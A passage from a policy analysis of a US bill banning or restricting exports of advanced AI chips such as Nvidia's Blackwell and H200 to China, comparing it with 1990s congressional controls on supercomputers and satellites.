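Both tiers exclude chips and products "not designed or marketed for use in a data center". This exempts gaming cards such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which has a TPP of about 6,700. Without the exclusion, Congress would be reviewing licences for a consumer product. Unlike the House's original bill, S. 4456 also exempts central processing units, the general-purpose processors found in every computer. This is probably because some server processors now have enough memory bandwidth to approach the covered threshold.

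BIS has a similar exclusion, but it ends at a TPP of 4,800, so the RTX 5090 still needs a licence for China. The exclusion in S. 4456 has no upper limit, which leaves the decision on these products to the executive. BIS's own controls would still apply to the card, but the executive could relax them without asking Congress.

China would need between five and six RTX 5090s to match the total processing performance (TPP) of one B200. Each RTX 5090 has only 32 gigabytes of memory and lacks the fast links that connect data-centre chips, so a group of them is badly suited to training large models. They can run small and medium-sized models well enough, and a buyer can mount them in a rack however they are marketed.

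Expensive workstations are harder to classify. Nvidia's DGX Station, for example, is a desk-side computer for offices, but it is built around a data-centre chip of the B300 class. Since S. 4456 excludes "products containing a restricted integrated circuit" if they are not for data centres, an exporter could argue that the ban covers the chip but not the workstation containing it. BIS would probably reject that reading, because exporting the computer also exports the chip. A performance ceiling on the exclusion, like the one in BIS's rule, would remove the ambiguity.

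### Many weaker chips together

TPP measures one chip at a time, but a data centre may contain tens of thousands, so a buyer can partly make up for weaker chips by using more of them. A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 and a density below 3.2 could fall outside S. 4456's numerical tests if its memory and links were also slow enough. About 15 of these chips would match the TPP of one B200, but the limits on memory and links would make the group less useful than its total TPP suggests. A chip with nearly 1,400 GB/s of memory bandwidth could have only about 300 GB/s of link bandwidth before the two together reached 1,700 GB/s, while a Blackwell chip has 1,800 GB/s of link bandwidth alone. In training, where chips must exchange results constantly, much of the group's arithmetic capacity would go unused.

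Covered chips are a much more practical substitute. A buyer needs only 2.3 H200s to match each B300 on 8-bit work, and the definitions don't limit how many it may have. S. 4456 addresses quantity in the licence review, where the Commerce Department would have to tell Congress how many chips each application involved and certify that the sale would not harm the US lead in total installed processing power. The bill defines the chips precisely but sets no number for this condition, so any limit on the total would depend on officials' judgement.

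### Shorter numbers

Designers have made AI chips faster partly by using shorter numbers, and TPP offsets this gain by multiplying speed by bit length. On a B200, each halving of the bit length from 16 to 8 to 4 doubles the speed and leaves the TPP at 36,000. Nvidia gave the B300 extra 4-bit speed, so it scores 36,000 at 8 bits but 54,000 at 4 bits. Nvidia deliberately made the B300 slow at 8-bit whole-number calculations, on which it would score no more than 3,000, barely above the H20. Because the highest result counts, a manufacturer cannot lower a chip's score by weakening one format and leaving the others strong.

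The B30A would score 18,000 at 8 bits, well below the restricted threshold, but 27,000 at 4 bits, well above it. Its density would probably put it in the restricted tier either way, though only narrowly at 8 bits (about 22 against a limit of 21). A B30A that first went on sale now would also fail the date test.

Weighting by bit length counts a 4-bit operation as half of an 8-bit one. That is fair if a model needs the longer numbers, but if 4 bits are enough, the shorter operation does the same job and TPP understates what the chip can do. A new chip with a TPP just under 2,400 could perform nearly 600 trillion 4-bit operations a second, twice as many as the H20 manages at 8 bits, yet the two would score about the same on the speed test. As models get better at working with short numbers, chips under the same threshold can provide more useful computing power.

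### Who may change the thresholds, and when

Fixed thresholds also become outdated as ordinary chips improve, a problem Congress had with speed limits on exported computers in the 1990s. Rubin already has a TPP of 140,000 on 8-bit arithmetic, nearly seven times the restricted threshold of 21,000, so by 2028 American companies may regard a chip at that threshold as obsolete. Supporters of a strict ban would welcome that, because China would fall further behind each year. But if Chinese manufacturers reached the threshold themselves, the ban would block American sales without denying China the capability.

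Under S. 4456, the head of BIS could add or modify the parameters of either tier, but only from 24 months after the Commerce Department had given Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy", a plan for staying ahead of China. BIS would then have to meet several conditions:

- The change must pose no adverse impact on national security.
- The Commerce Department must consult the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees, and send them an updated strategy, at least 30 days before the change takes effect.
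- The Operating Committee for Export Policy, on which several departments sit, must approve the change by majority vote.

Mast's original bill was looser, with a wait of 18 months and only the committee vote.

S. 4456 sets no deadline for the strategy, so the 24-month wait before BIS can change a threshold has no fixed starting date. The Commerce Department would have a reason to hurry if it wanted to allow H200 sales, because it would have to deny every application for a covered chip until 14 days after submitting the strategy. Even if the bill had become law in mid-December 2026 and the department had submitted the strategy the same day, BIS could not have changed a threshold before mid-December 2028, about five weeks before the end of Trump's term.

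The statute would limit BIS's power to loosen controls more than its power to tighten them. BIS would keep its ordinary powers to control additional chips by regulation, and anything it added to code 3A090 would immediately become a covered chip. It could not remove a chip from either tier by rewriting its own list, because the statute's numerical tests would still apply.

In April 2026, John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, proposed a different approach. His bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *SCALE Act* (2026), would have the Commerce Secretary work with the Director of National Intelligence to set a "rolling annual standard" for chip sales to certain countries. Updating the standard every year makes it less likely to become obsolete, but it also gives back to the executive each year some of the discretion that the sponsors of the AI OVERWATCH Act want to remove.

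The lock on the threshold may also explain why news reports called the House committee's measure a two-year ban. In S. 4456, the duty to refuse licences for restricted chips never expires, but BIS gains the power to raise the threshold after two years. Banks's phrase for the negotiated version, "at least 18 months", could describe a shorter lock or a ban with an expiry date. If the ban expired, Blackwell sales would return to BIS's ordinary licensing rules unless Congress renewed it, whereas under a lock the ban would continue until BIS won the committee's vote to raise the threshold.

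## What a ban changes when a licence is already required

If a cloud company in Shanghai ordered 10,000 B200s and 10,000 H200s from Nvidia, Nvidia would need a licence for each order, both today and under the AI OVERWATCH Act. The act would remove officials' discretion over the B200s and add several steps, some of them in Congress, before officials could approve the H200s.

BIS would almost certainly turn down the B200 order now, because it presumes denial for Blackwell chips bound for China. But no statute requires it to. Officials could make an exception, or BIS could amend its regulation to review the B200 case by case, as it did for the H200 in January 2026. The H200 order already gets this more lenient review, subject to a long list of conditions.

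### The January 2026 rule

BIS released the rule on 13 January 2026, and it took effect two days later. According to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), Nvidia must report the H200's processing performance, memory, link speed and peak power, and explain any changes to the specifications. An independent laboratory must also test the product in the United States before export. The test guards against a chip that outperforms its data sheet, but it does not affect what happens to the chip in China.

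Several conditions protect American buyers. Nvidia must certify that the United States has enough supply, that the sale will not delay any American customer, and that production for China will not take foundry capacity from similar or better chips for American users. Senator Jim Banks's office said the rule incorporated the core principles of the GAIN AI Act, which negotiators had dropped a month earlier.

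The rule also requires that the total processing performance shipped to China and Macau stay below 50% of what is shipped to American customers for use in the United States. Khawam describes this as a limit on each chip model, so Nvidia would need to have sold more than 20,000 H200s in the United States before it could send 10,000 to Shanghai. By Khawam's figures, the cap would let China acquire nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. In 8-bit speed, that roughly equals 400,000 B300s. The executive could therefore license a very large amount of computing power for China without approving any Blackwell chips.

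The most demanding conditions concern the customer. Nvidia must submit the Shanghai company's procedures for checking its clients, describe the company's physical security, and identify remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other jurisdictions. If the company sells AI as a service, it must also promise not to transfer model weights (the trained parameters of a model) without disclosure.

BIS would struggle to check much of this. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security found "significant verification challenges", because a company can move chips elsewhere once they are inside China. The most likely buyers also have documented ties to the Chinese military. The Defense Department lists Tencent, for example, as a Chinese military company. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, concluded from the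 rule that no policy could be permissive, enforceable and protective of national security at once. Commerce Secretary Lutnick defended the conditions in February, telling Congress that Nvidia "must live with" them.

### The 25% payment

When Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow H200 sales, he said 25% of the proceeds would go to the United States. A direct charge on exports would have faced two legal obstacles. The Constitution forbids any tax or duty on "Articles exported from any State", and the Supreme Court enforces this strictly. In 1998 it unanimously struck down a harbour tax as applied to exports. ECRA also prohibits fees for licence applications.

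The administration taxed imports instead. On 14 January 2026, Trump proclaimed a 25% tariff on chips in two narrow performance ranges:

- a TPP of 14,000 to 17,500 and memory bandwidth of 4,500 to 5,000 GB/s, which includes the H200;
- a TPP of 20,800 to 21,100 and memory bandwidth of 5,800 to 6,200 GB/s, which includes AMD's MI325X.

TSMC makes these chips in Taiwan, and a chip shipped directly from there to Shanghai would not incur an American tariff. The January rule's testing requirement brings the chips through the United States, where the tariff applies. The proclamation exempts chips for large American data centres, research, start-ups, public bodies and several other domestic uses, so the tariff falls mainly on chips that will be re-exported. It also applies when the buyer is outside China, for example when a company brings H200s into the United States before selling them to a customer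 in Europe.

Khawam notes that critics have questioned the tariff's legality. They can argue that it is effectively an export tax, since importers usually owe nothing on a chip that stays in the country. The government can reply that the importer owes the duty on arrival, and that a Taiwanese-made chip in the country for a test is not an article exported "from any State". The tariff also relies on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security, and it is hard to see how a chip does so by entering the country for a test before export. Nvidia and AMD are best placed to sue, but they want the sales and have good reason not to antagonise the government that licenses them.

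S. 4456 neither approves nor prohibits the payment. The bill would reduce the revenue only by stopping or slowing H200 sales.

### The B200 order under the act

Under the U.S. Senate bill, S. 4456, BIS "shall deny all licenses" for restricted chips such as the B200 if the buyer is in a country of concern. Nvidia could no longer win a licence by arguing that a particular customer was harmless, and BIS could no longer change the policy by amending its own regulation. The bill also gives the president no waiver, unlike the Arms Export Control Act, which lets him bypass congressional review of weapons sales by certifying an emergency. Khawam defends the omission, arguing that no plausible emergency would require the United States to rush advanced AI chips to China, Russia or Iran.

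The Shanghai company could not avoid the ban by ordering through a foreign subsidiary, because the bill would put into law BIS's existing test, which depends on where the buyer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. Who owns shares in the company or uses its computers does not matter. A Chinese-founded company that moved its own and its parent's headquarters to Singapore would seem to fall outside the ban. So would a Malaysian data-centre owner with Chinese tenants, unless another rule covered the rental.

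If BIS issued a B200 licence anyway, it would break the law, but it is unclear who could stop it. ECRA exempts BIS's decisions from most of the law under which people ordinarily sue federal agencies, and S. 4456 would put the ban in ECRA, so a rival company or campaign group would probably have trouble getting a court to hear its case. Congress could still hold hearings, cut budgets and refuse to confirm nominees. Nvidia's lawyers might also hesitate to rely on a licence that a later administration could call void.

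### The H200 order under the act

BIS could still license the H200, which is a covered chip. But S. 4456 would first cancel every existing licence for covered chips going to buyers from countries of concern. The Shanghai company would lose any approval it had received under the January rule. A company with a licence for the weaker H20 would lose it too, because the H20's fast memory makes it a covered chip.

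BIS would have to refuse any new application from Nvidia within one business day of receiving it. These refusals would continue until 14 days after the Commerce Department sent Congress its AI strategy. The strategy has no deadline, so the freeze could last two weeks or several years.

The Commerce Department would have to write the strategy with the Defense, Energy and State Departments and the White House science office, in coordination with the Director of National Intelligence. Besides describing how to stay ahead, the strategy would have to estimate China's chip production for fiscal years 2026 and 2027 and determine whether China would reduce its own chip programme if it could buy American chips. Sacks's case for selling the H200 depends heavily on whether it would. An administration that wanted to resume sales would have to state its conclusion in writing, alongside an estimate of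 what China could achieve with domestic chips alone.

After the freeze, BIS would have to send Congress each application it planned to approve, with the number of chips, the buyer, the licence conditions and several certifications. Under the January rule, the exporter does most of the certifying. S. 4456 would require the department itself to certify that the sale would not harm national security, the defence industry's access to chips and memory, or the American lead in total installed computing power.

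One of the bill's certifications would require the department to confirm that it had "verifiable and enforceable mechanisms" to ensure that the buyer had never supported, and never would support, China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, even indirectly. That would be very hard to confirm honestly. The department would also have to explain how the licence conditions deal with any law like China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires organisations to assist state intelligence work. Read literally, these requirements would rule out sales to most large Chinese technology companies, and certainly to Tencent. But the bill leaves the judgement to the same department that wants to approve the sale, so an administration willing to sign could probably go ahead.

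S. 4456 also bars general licences, which authorise a whole class of exports without individual applications. BIS could not, for example, approve all H200 sales to Chinese internet companies at once. But the bill sets no maximum size for a single application, so a buyer could ask for a year's supply in one.

| | B200 now | B200 under S. 4456 | H200 now | H200 under S. 4456 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
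| Licensing policy | Presumption of denial | Mandatory refusal | Case-by-case review | Mandatory refusal until 14 days after the strategy, then individual review |
| Notice to Congress before approval | None | Not applicable | None | 30 days, or 60 in summer |
| Can the executive approve the sale? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, after the freeze and the notice period |

An H200 licence would take at least 44 days from the submission of the strategy, because a 14-day freeze would be followed by 30 days' notice to Congress. The department's own review would add to that. The notice period would be 60 days for any licence that BIS sent to Congress between 10 July and 7 September, when members are often away.

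### Congressional review and the veto

S. 4456 gives Congress information and time, but no procedure for rejecting a licence. Under Mast's June amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives, BIS could not issue a licence if Congress enacted a joint resolution against it within 30 days. A joint resolution must pass both chambers and go to the president, who can veto it. To override a veto, Congress would need two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted.

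Congress cannot easily avoid the president's veto. The arms-sales law once let it block a sale by a resolution that did not go to the president, but in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that such legislative vetoes were unconstitutional.

Advocates present the chip review as a proven system, and FDD Action's *H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) equates it with the oversight Congress has had over arms sales since 1976. By Khawam's count, members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions against arms sales in that time, and none has stopped a sale. In 2019 Congress passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override the vetoes. In 1986 Ronald Reagan vetoed a resolution against a missile sale to Saudi Arabia, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding him. By then Reagan had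 removed Stinger anti-aircraft missiles from the sale to win over senators, so the resolution still changed what the Saudis received.

The committees have most of their influence before formal notice, through an informal process. The State Department normally tells them about a planned arms sale 20 to 40 days before it gives formal notice, and it usually waits if a committee leader objects. No law requires it to wait, and in February 2025 the Trump administration gave formal notice of $8 billion in arms sales to Israel despite an objection. Khawam doubts that a similar custom would develop for AI chips under an administration that opposes the bill's purpose.

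Mast's version would also be weaker than the arms-sales law, which lets senators force a vote on a resolution even if the committee has ignored it. Mast's amendment has no such procedure, so party leaders could let the 30 days run out. Both require the resolution to become law within a fixed period, which is 30 days in Mast's version and for most arms sales. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill, so Congress would have to finish by about the 18th day. If it passed the resolution on the 20th, he could neither sign nor veto it until the deadline had passed, and BIS could then issue the licence. In summer the amendment extends the notice period to 60 days but leaves the deadline for the resolution at 30.

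Congressional review would do little to stop a president determined to sell H200s, because opponents would need two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto. It would still force him to defend each sale in front of two committees, and the delay might put off some buyers. The ban on Blackwell licences is much stronger because supporters of a sale would have to get a new law through both chambers to make it legal.

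### Easier exports to the rest of the world

Another part of S. 4456 would loosen controls. American companies that the Commerce Department designated as "trusted" could send covered chips to most countries without a licence, provided they kept ownership and control of the chips. The exemption would not apply to Hong Kong, Macau or countries under a US arms embargo. Every restricted chip is also a covered chip, so the exemption would include Blackwell. If Microsoft were designated, for example, it could fill a data centre in Malaysia with B200s without waiting for BIS to approve a licence.

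To qualify, a company would have to keep at least half of its total processing performance in the United States. Entities based in countries of concern could own no more than 10% of the company. It would also have to check its customers, meet standards for physical security and remote access, and complete yearly audits or attestations. The department would have 90 days after enactment to write the detailed requirements.

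Khawam sees this as an attempt to tie allied countries to American technology before they turn to Chinese suppliers. The exemption might also affect where banned chips end up. A Chinese company that cannot import B200s may try to rent them abroad, where the exemption would make it easier for American cloud companies to install them. The effect would depend largely on how strictly the department wrote the rules on remote access and customer checks.

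### How the negotiated text differs

The defence bill that went public on 8 December changes several of these terms, most importantly the time limit. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, cite McGuire as saying that it would ban Blackwell exports to China "for the next 18 months". Banks's office similarly said that the Senate's July version affirmed Trump's policy and extended it for 18 months. Both descriptions suggest that the ban itself would expire, not only the lock on its thresholds.

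The negotiated bill seems to give Congress more power over less advanced chips than S. 4456 would have. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Congress would have 30 days to block licences. If blocking a licence takes a joint resolution, as in Mast's version, the president could veto that resolution. The negotiated bill would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips, which S. 4456 does not mention.

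Some of the certifications in the negotiated bill, including the one on foundry capacity, come from the January rule. Writing them into statute would make it harder for BIS to drop them, but it also builds on the executive's decision to allow H200 sales. The July summary from Banks's office does not mention the two clauses of S. 4456 that would most abruptly interrupt those sales, the cancellation of current licences and the temporary freeze. If the final text omits them, an exporter with a valid H200 licence could keep shipping.

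### The effect on current sales

If no Blackwell licence for China exists, the ban would not stop any current legal sale or free any Blackwell chips for American customers, because China's legal share is already zero. FDD Action, which supports the ban, says that the act would codify Trump's existing prohibition. Smugglers, who already break the law, would continue to do so.

The H200 provisions could affect trade sooner, but there may be little H200 trade to affect. Faisal reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s and has told investors not to expect revenue from China. Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion there in its latest quarter from less advanced chips. If part of that came from licensed H20s, the cancellation clause in S. 4456 would have interrupted those sales, even though H20s are far weaker than Blackwell chips.

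The ban's main effect is to remove the president's current option to approve Blackwell sales to China, so it would not reduce those sales if he was never going to approve them. The expected reduction is roughly the chance that he would have approved sales during the 18 months, multiplied by the chance that Beijing would then have let Chinese companies buy the chips and by the number they would have bought. For illustration, a 20% chance of American approval, a 50% chance of Chinese consent and sales of 500,000 chips would give an expected reduction of 50,000 chips.

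The first probability was probably not negligible in 2026. The Trump administration went from banning the H20 to approving the much stronger H200 in eight months, and Nvidia had already proposed the B30A, a smaller Blackwell chip for China. While the ban lasted, it would be pointless for Nvidia to develop such a chip.

### What the executive would still control

Even under S. 4456, which is stricter than the negotiated bill on several points, the administration would keep considerable power:

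- BIS would classify each chip, and so decide doubtful cases such as whether a product is for use in data centres.
- BIS and the Justice Department would decide how hard to look for violations. In January 2026 Congress passed a spending package with at least $10 million for BIS to enforce its AI chip rules.
- The Commerce Department would choose when to submit the strategy, and therefore when H200 licensing could restart.
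- The State Department could add other arms-embargoed countries to the list of countries of concern, or decline to.
- The Commerce Department would write the standards for trusted American companies and decide which of them qualified.

These powers matter much more for the H200 than for the B200. The B200's performance is so far above the threshold that BIS could hardly avoid classifying it as restricted. Many B200s could still reach China through third countries if a ban were weakly enforced.

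### Commitment and bargaining power

Supporters of a statutory ban value its predictability. As long as the president can change the policy at any time, Chinese companies have a reason to wait for a better offer. After the administration allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, Beijing told companies not to buy the chip. Khawam thinks Beijing wanted to protect domestic chipmakers and to press Washington for a more advanced chip. By December, Washington had offered the H200. If Beijing knew that no president could offer Blackwell, it would have less to gain by holding out. A fixed policy might also help American diplomats, who are asking allies to give up sales of chipmaking equipment to China. That request would be harder to justify if Washington might approve Blackwell exports the following month.

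But Chinese chipmakers would benefit from the same certainty. An investor in a new Huawei production line has to consider the risk that Nvidia will return to the market with a far better product. A ban removes much of that risk while it lasts. An 18-month term limits this effect, since a new production line may take longer than that to pay off. The short term also makes the commitment less credible to Beijing, which can wait for the ban to expire.

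The president would also have less to offer China in negotiations. He could still offer H200s, lower tariffs or the removal of a Chinese company from the Entity List, but not the chips that China's AI companies want most. Even if Huawei produced an equivalent to the B200, only Congress could lift the ban early. It moves slowly, and few members would want to vote for selling advanced chips to China.

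Khawam would prefer to apply the arms-sales procedure to Blackwell too, with informal consultation and no emergency waiver. The administration could then withdraw a controversial sale quietly, and the system could adapt as the technology changed. Khawam concedes that this works only if the administration accepts congressional oversight as legitimate, and that the bill's drafters probably concluded they could not count on that. If they were right, an outright ban is more reliable, at least until it expires and its supporters need votes to renew it.

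## What happened when Congress fixed controls on computers and satellites in the 1990s

Congress has used the defence bill to overrule a president's looser export policy before. It did so for powerful computers in November 1997 and for commercial satellites in October 1998, as the Arms Control Association's *Congress Returns Export Control Over Satellites to State Department* points out. President Clinton had recently relaxed both sets of rules, and American companies were then suspected of helping Chinese weapons programmes. The computer law delayed some sales by a few days, while the satellite law in effect stopped China from launching American satellites.

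### Ten days' notice for computers

US export rules at the time measured computer performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From January 1996, companies could sell machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence to civilian buyers in about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Sales to military buyers there needed a licence above 2,000 MTOPS, so the system depended on exporters knowing who their customers were. In 1997, a Sun Microsystems computer was found at a weapons research institute of the Chinese army, allegedly sold by a Hong Kong distributor (McLoughlin and Fergusson, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, 2006). IBM and Silicon Graphics were under federal investigation over alleged shipments to nuclear weapon design sites in Russia and China.

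The Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers* describes how the law came about. The group, which works against nuclear proliferation, had asked Congress to require a licence for every computer above 2,000 MTOPS going to these countries. The House agreed and the Senate refused, both by large margins, so negotiators settled on a notice requirement. Before shipping such a computer, an exporter had to tell the Commerce Department, which had 24 hours to inform the Defense, Energy and State Departments and the arms control agency. The exporter could ship unless one of them objected within ten days, in which case it had to apply for a licence.

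The president could raise the 2,000 threshold, but only 180 days after sending Congress a report. The report had to cover the availability of comparable machines from other countries, all potential military uses, and the effect of those uses on national security. The Commerce Department also had to check on every computer after delivery.

William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the department, predicted that "the absurdity of this provision" would soon become obvious because computers were improving so fast. In April 1997 he had told Congress that companies were exporting about two computers a week that the law would cover. Between November 1997 and August 1999, the government approved the export of 4,092 such computers to these countries, or about 44 a week, according to *Export Controls* (1999), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. China accounted for 1,924 of them. Only 141 of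 the 4,092 needed a licence.

The department also fell behind on its checks. GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* found that the department had completed 104 of the 390 required for fiscal 1998. By early 2002, more than 700 checks were overdue in China, where the government decided when American inspectors could visit.

### Ordinary processors overtake the threshold

By October 1999, less than two years after the law passed, AMD and Motorola each sold a single processor that exceeded 2,000 MTOPS. Clinton and then George W. Bush raised the limits five times in two and a half years:

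| Announced | Licence needed above, civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Notice needed above (MTOPS) | New notice level in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 | Early 2000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 | August 2000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | February 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | March 2001 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | March 2002 |

The licence threshold for civilian buyers rose 27-fold over this period, and Congress let every increase take effect. The 180-day wait applied only to increases in the notice level, so the president could raise the licence threshold sooner. From October 2000, for example, a Chinese company could buy a 28,000 MTOPS machine without a licence, but until late February the exporter had to give notice of any sale above 12,500 MTOPS, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *White House Announcement of February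 3, 2006* (2006). For a few months, the 180-day wait therefore delayed some sales by ten days. Congress still cut the wait to 60 days in October 2000.

The reports to Congress were a weak check. The August 2000 report covered 22 of the 172 military uses identified in an earlier government study, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000). To justify raising the threshold to 190,000 MTOPS, the Bush administration said that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors would be widely available by early 2002, and named ten manufacturers. GAO contacted all ten for *Export Controls* (2002) and found that only Unisys was making such a server. The administration had relied on what the industry told it, and senior Commerce officials said they lacked the resources to study foreign availability themselves.

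In 2006 Bush replaced MTOPS with a new measure, weighted teraflops. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) again found the reasoning incomplete. Since 2002, the Commerce Department had licensed 29 computers with extensive conditions. Under the new threshold, 28 of them could go to countries such as China without a licence or conditions.

The H200 provisions of the AI OVERWATCH Act also depend on the executive reporting to Congress, in this case through a strategy and certifications. Auditors criticised the reports on computer controls as thin for years, but the thresholds still rose. Requiring an administration to explain its decisions restrains it only if Congress is prepared to act when the explanation is poor.

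The law was harder to repeal than to work around. Clinton recommended repeal in January 2001, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, proposed ending this kind of control on computers that year. In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 to keep the law. President Obama was still sending Congress the required report in June 2016, when he raised the notice level to 12.5 weighted teraflops (*Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting a Report on Digital Computer Exports*). The provisions remain in the notes to the US Code (Counsel Stack, *50 U.S.C. § 4604*).

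### Clusters of uncontrolled machines

A buyer could also get around the threshold by linking ordinary computers into a cluster. By 2000, clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the licence threshold set that August. GAO concluded that controlling individual machines was ineffective. Officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that people in China and India knew how to build clusters.

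The same officials said that clusters were harder to run than to build. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. The Defense Department concluded in an October 2001 analysis that a cluster did not match a single high-performance machine. The State Department disagreed, arguing that clustering had already made the controls unworkable. In 2002, GAO leaned towards the Defense Department's view and warned that the 190,000 threshold would let countries of concern buy computers they had struggled to build. This is compatible with GAO's earlier conclusion, because controls that failed to withhold raw computing power could still make it less reliable and more laborious to use.

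Even this benefit depended on officials refusing licences, and they rarely did. In 2001 the Commerce Department received 16 applications for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more and approved 15, including six for China. According to an Energy Department report the same year, machines with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS would already significantly help China's nuclear weapon designers.

American manufacturers lost little business to foreign rivals. According to GAO's *Export Controls*, testimony based on a 1998 study, they reported losing no sales to them in these countries. Japan, the only serious rival, had its own export controls and in 2001 sold none of the most powerful systems to China, Russia or India. Buyers who wanted to avoid the controls turned to clusters, but American companies dominated the processor market, so much of that money probably still went to the United States.

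### Satellites become munitions

In 1996, Clinton moved commercial satellites from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of goods with both civilian and military uses. That year a Chinese rocket failed while carrying Intelsat 708, a satellite built by the American company Loral. An insurance broker demanded an explanation before it would cover further launches, and Loral took part in the Chinese inquiry. Hughes, another American manufacturer, had allegedly helped China investigate an earlier failure. Advice on satellite launchers can also improve ballistic missiles, and the US government fined both companies heavily. Hoffner (2020) points out in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* that their violations mainly concerned the rockets, which the satellite licences had never covered. Several members of Congress still blamed the looser satellite rules.

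U.S. Congress' *Public Law 105-261, Strom Thurmond NDAA for FY 1999, Sections 1511-1522* returned all satellites and related items to the munitions list from 15 March 1999 and took away the president's power to move them off again. No other goods with civilian uses had this status by law. The law also required the Defense Department to monitor launches abroad at the exporter's expense, except in NATO countries and other major allies.

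Reclassifying satellites as munitions amounted to a ban on launching them from China, because the US arms embargo on China applied to everything on the munitions list. The law did not expressly forbid these launches, and even listed what a president must report to Congress when waiving the existing restrictions on them.

It also affected customers with no connection to China. A Canadian or French company buying an American satellite now needed the State Department's approval. The Commerce Department had worked to a 90-day limit, while the State Department had no deadline and fewer staff for the job.

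### European satellites on Chinese rockets

In 2002 the French manufacturer Alcatel Space began marketing a satellite without American parts, so customers could launch it cheaply from China. The industry called it "ITAR-free" after the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the rules for the munitions list. The first one flew in April 2005. Over about a decade, Chinese rockets carried around half a dozen satellites and payloads from Alcatel and its successor, Thales Alenia Space, according to SpaceNews. One was W3C, which the French operator Eutelsat launched in October 2011 (Connectivity Business News).

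American companies' share of the world satellite manufacturing market fell from 63% in 1996 to 1998 to 41% in 2002 to 2005. TIME's *China's Takeoff in the Space Industry* reports that manufacturers put the earlier share at 80%, which would make the fall much steeper. Alcatel's share doubled from about 10% in 1998 to more than 20% in 2004, according to The Space Review.

Estimates of lost sales vary:

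- A 2007 study led by the Air Force Research Laboratory, with help from the Commerce Department, put them at $2.35 billion for 2003 to 2006. That was about 1% of American space revenue, but equal to 17% of foreign sales.
- A Commerce Department study in 2014 estimated between $988 million and $2 billion for 2009 to 2012.
- The Space Review's figure for American satellite manufacturers is $2.5 billion to $6 billion since 1999.

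The first two come from company surveys, and the third draws on conversations with satellite executives. Companies that wanted looser rules had a reason to blame the rules for lost contracts, and losing bidders often don't know why the customer chose someone else. The 2014 survey is better evidence of how foreign companies reacted. 257 respondents said the US rules had led foreign organisations to avoid American parts or design them out, and 223 said the rules had encouraged "ITAR-free" products. Only 23 had moved production or research out of the United States because of the rules.

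### Why the American share fell, and recovered

Hoffner thinks the usual account overstates the law's effect. The industry counts a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, at least three years after most orders. The high share in 1996 to 1998 therefore reflects satellites ordered earlier in the decade, when the munitions rules also applied. The industry did not count revenue from the first satellite without American parts until 2005, so such sales can hardly explain a decline that was visible by 2002. There was also a recession in the early 2000s, as well as the collapse of the dot-com boom, in which the American satellite operators Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt.

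The timing doesn't show whether the law or the crash caused the decline, because most satellites launched from 2002 to 2005 were ordered after the law took effect and around the time of the crash. But the recovery shows that the law did not do the American industry lasting damage on the scale its critics had described. By 2013, the American share had reached 69%, higher than before the law, even though satellites were still on the munitions list. Hoffner concedes that the share might have been higher under looser rules, and companies were still reporting lost sales from 2009 to 2012.

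The French alternative was also less independent than advertised. A State Department investigation found that the best-selling "ITAR-free" model had always contained American parts, some of which the New York supplier Aeroflex had shipped without the required licence. When US rules then kept Thales Alenia Space from sending a satellite for Turkmenistan to China for launch, the company booked a launch with the American company SpaceX instead. By 2013 Thales had abandoned the "ITAR-free" line.

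Congress wanted the export rules to keep missile technology from China, but China mainly lost foreign launch business. In *Globalizing small-satellite supply chain makes US ITAR regulations less relevant*, de Selding judges that the rules completely failed to slow China's rocket development, because China had plenty of its own satellites to launch, but that they did stunt its growth as an exporter of launches. The sums were modest, since launches made up less than 3% of the satellite industry's revenue.

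### The reversal that left out China

Congress had to pass another defence act to undo the law. That act, for fiscal 2013, gave the president back the power to decide how to control commercial satellites. The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, welcomed the change as the end of "inflexible, military-level controls" (SatNews' *Aerospace Industries Association (AIA)… Bye, Bye, Inflexibility* (2012)). Most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department's list in November 2014, more than 15 years after they had left it.

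Congress kept the bar on exports to China. Kevin Wolf, the Commerce official responsible for export rules, said in 2016 that no American content, however insignificant, could go there, even inside a foreign satellite. The usual allowance for foreign products with a minimal share of American content does not apply. Hoffner suspects that the China bar made the reform politically possible by removing the main risk of loosening the rules for everyone else.

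The new arrangement has not driven American parts out of European satellites. According to Space Intel Report, Thales Alenia Space said in April 2026 that US technology restrictions were a risk but not a showstopper, and that it still spent more than $100 million a year in the United States.

### How far the comparison holds for AI chips

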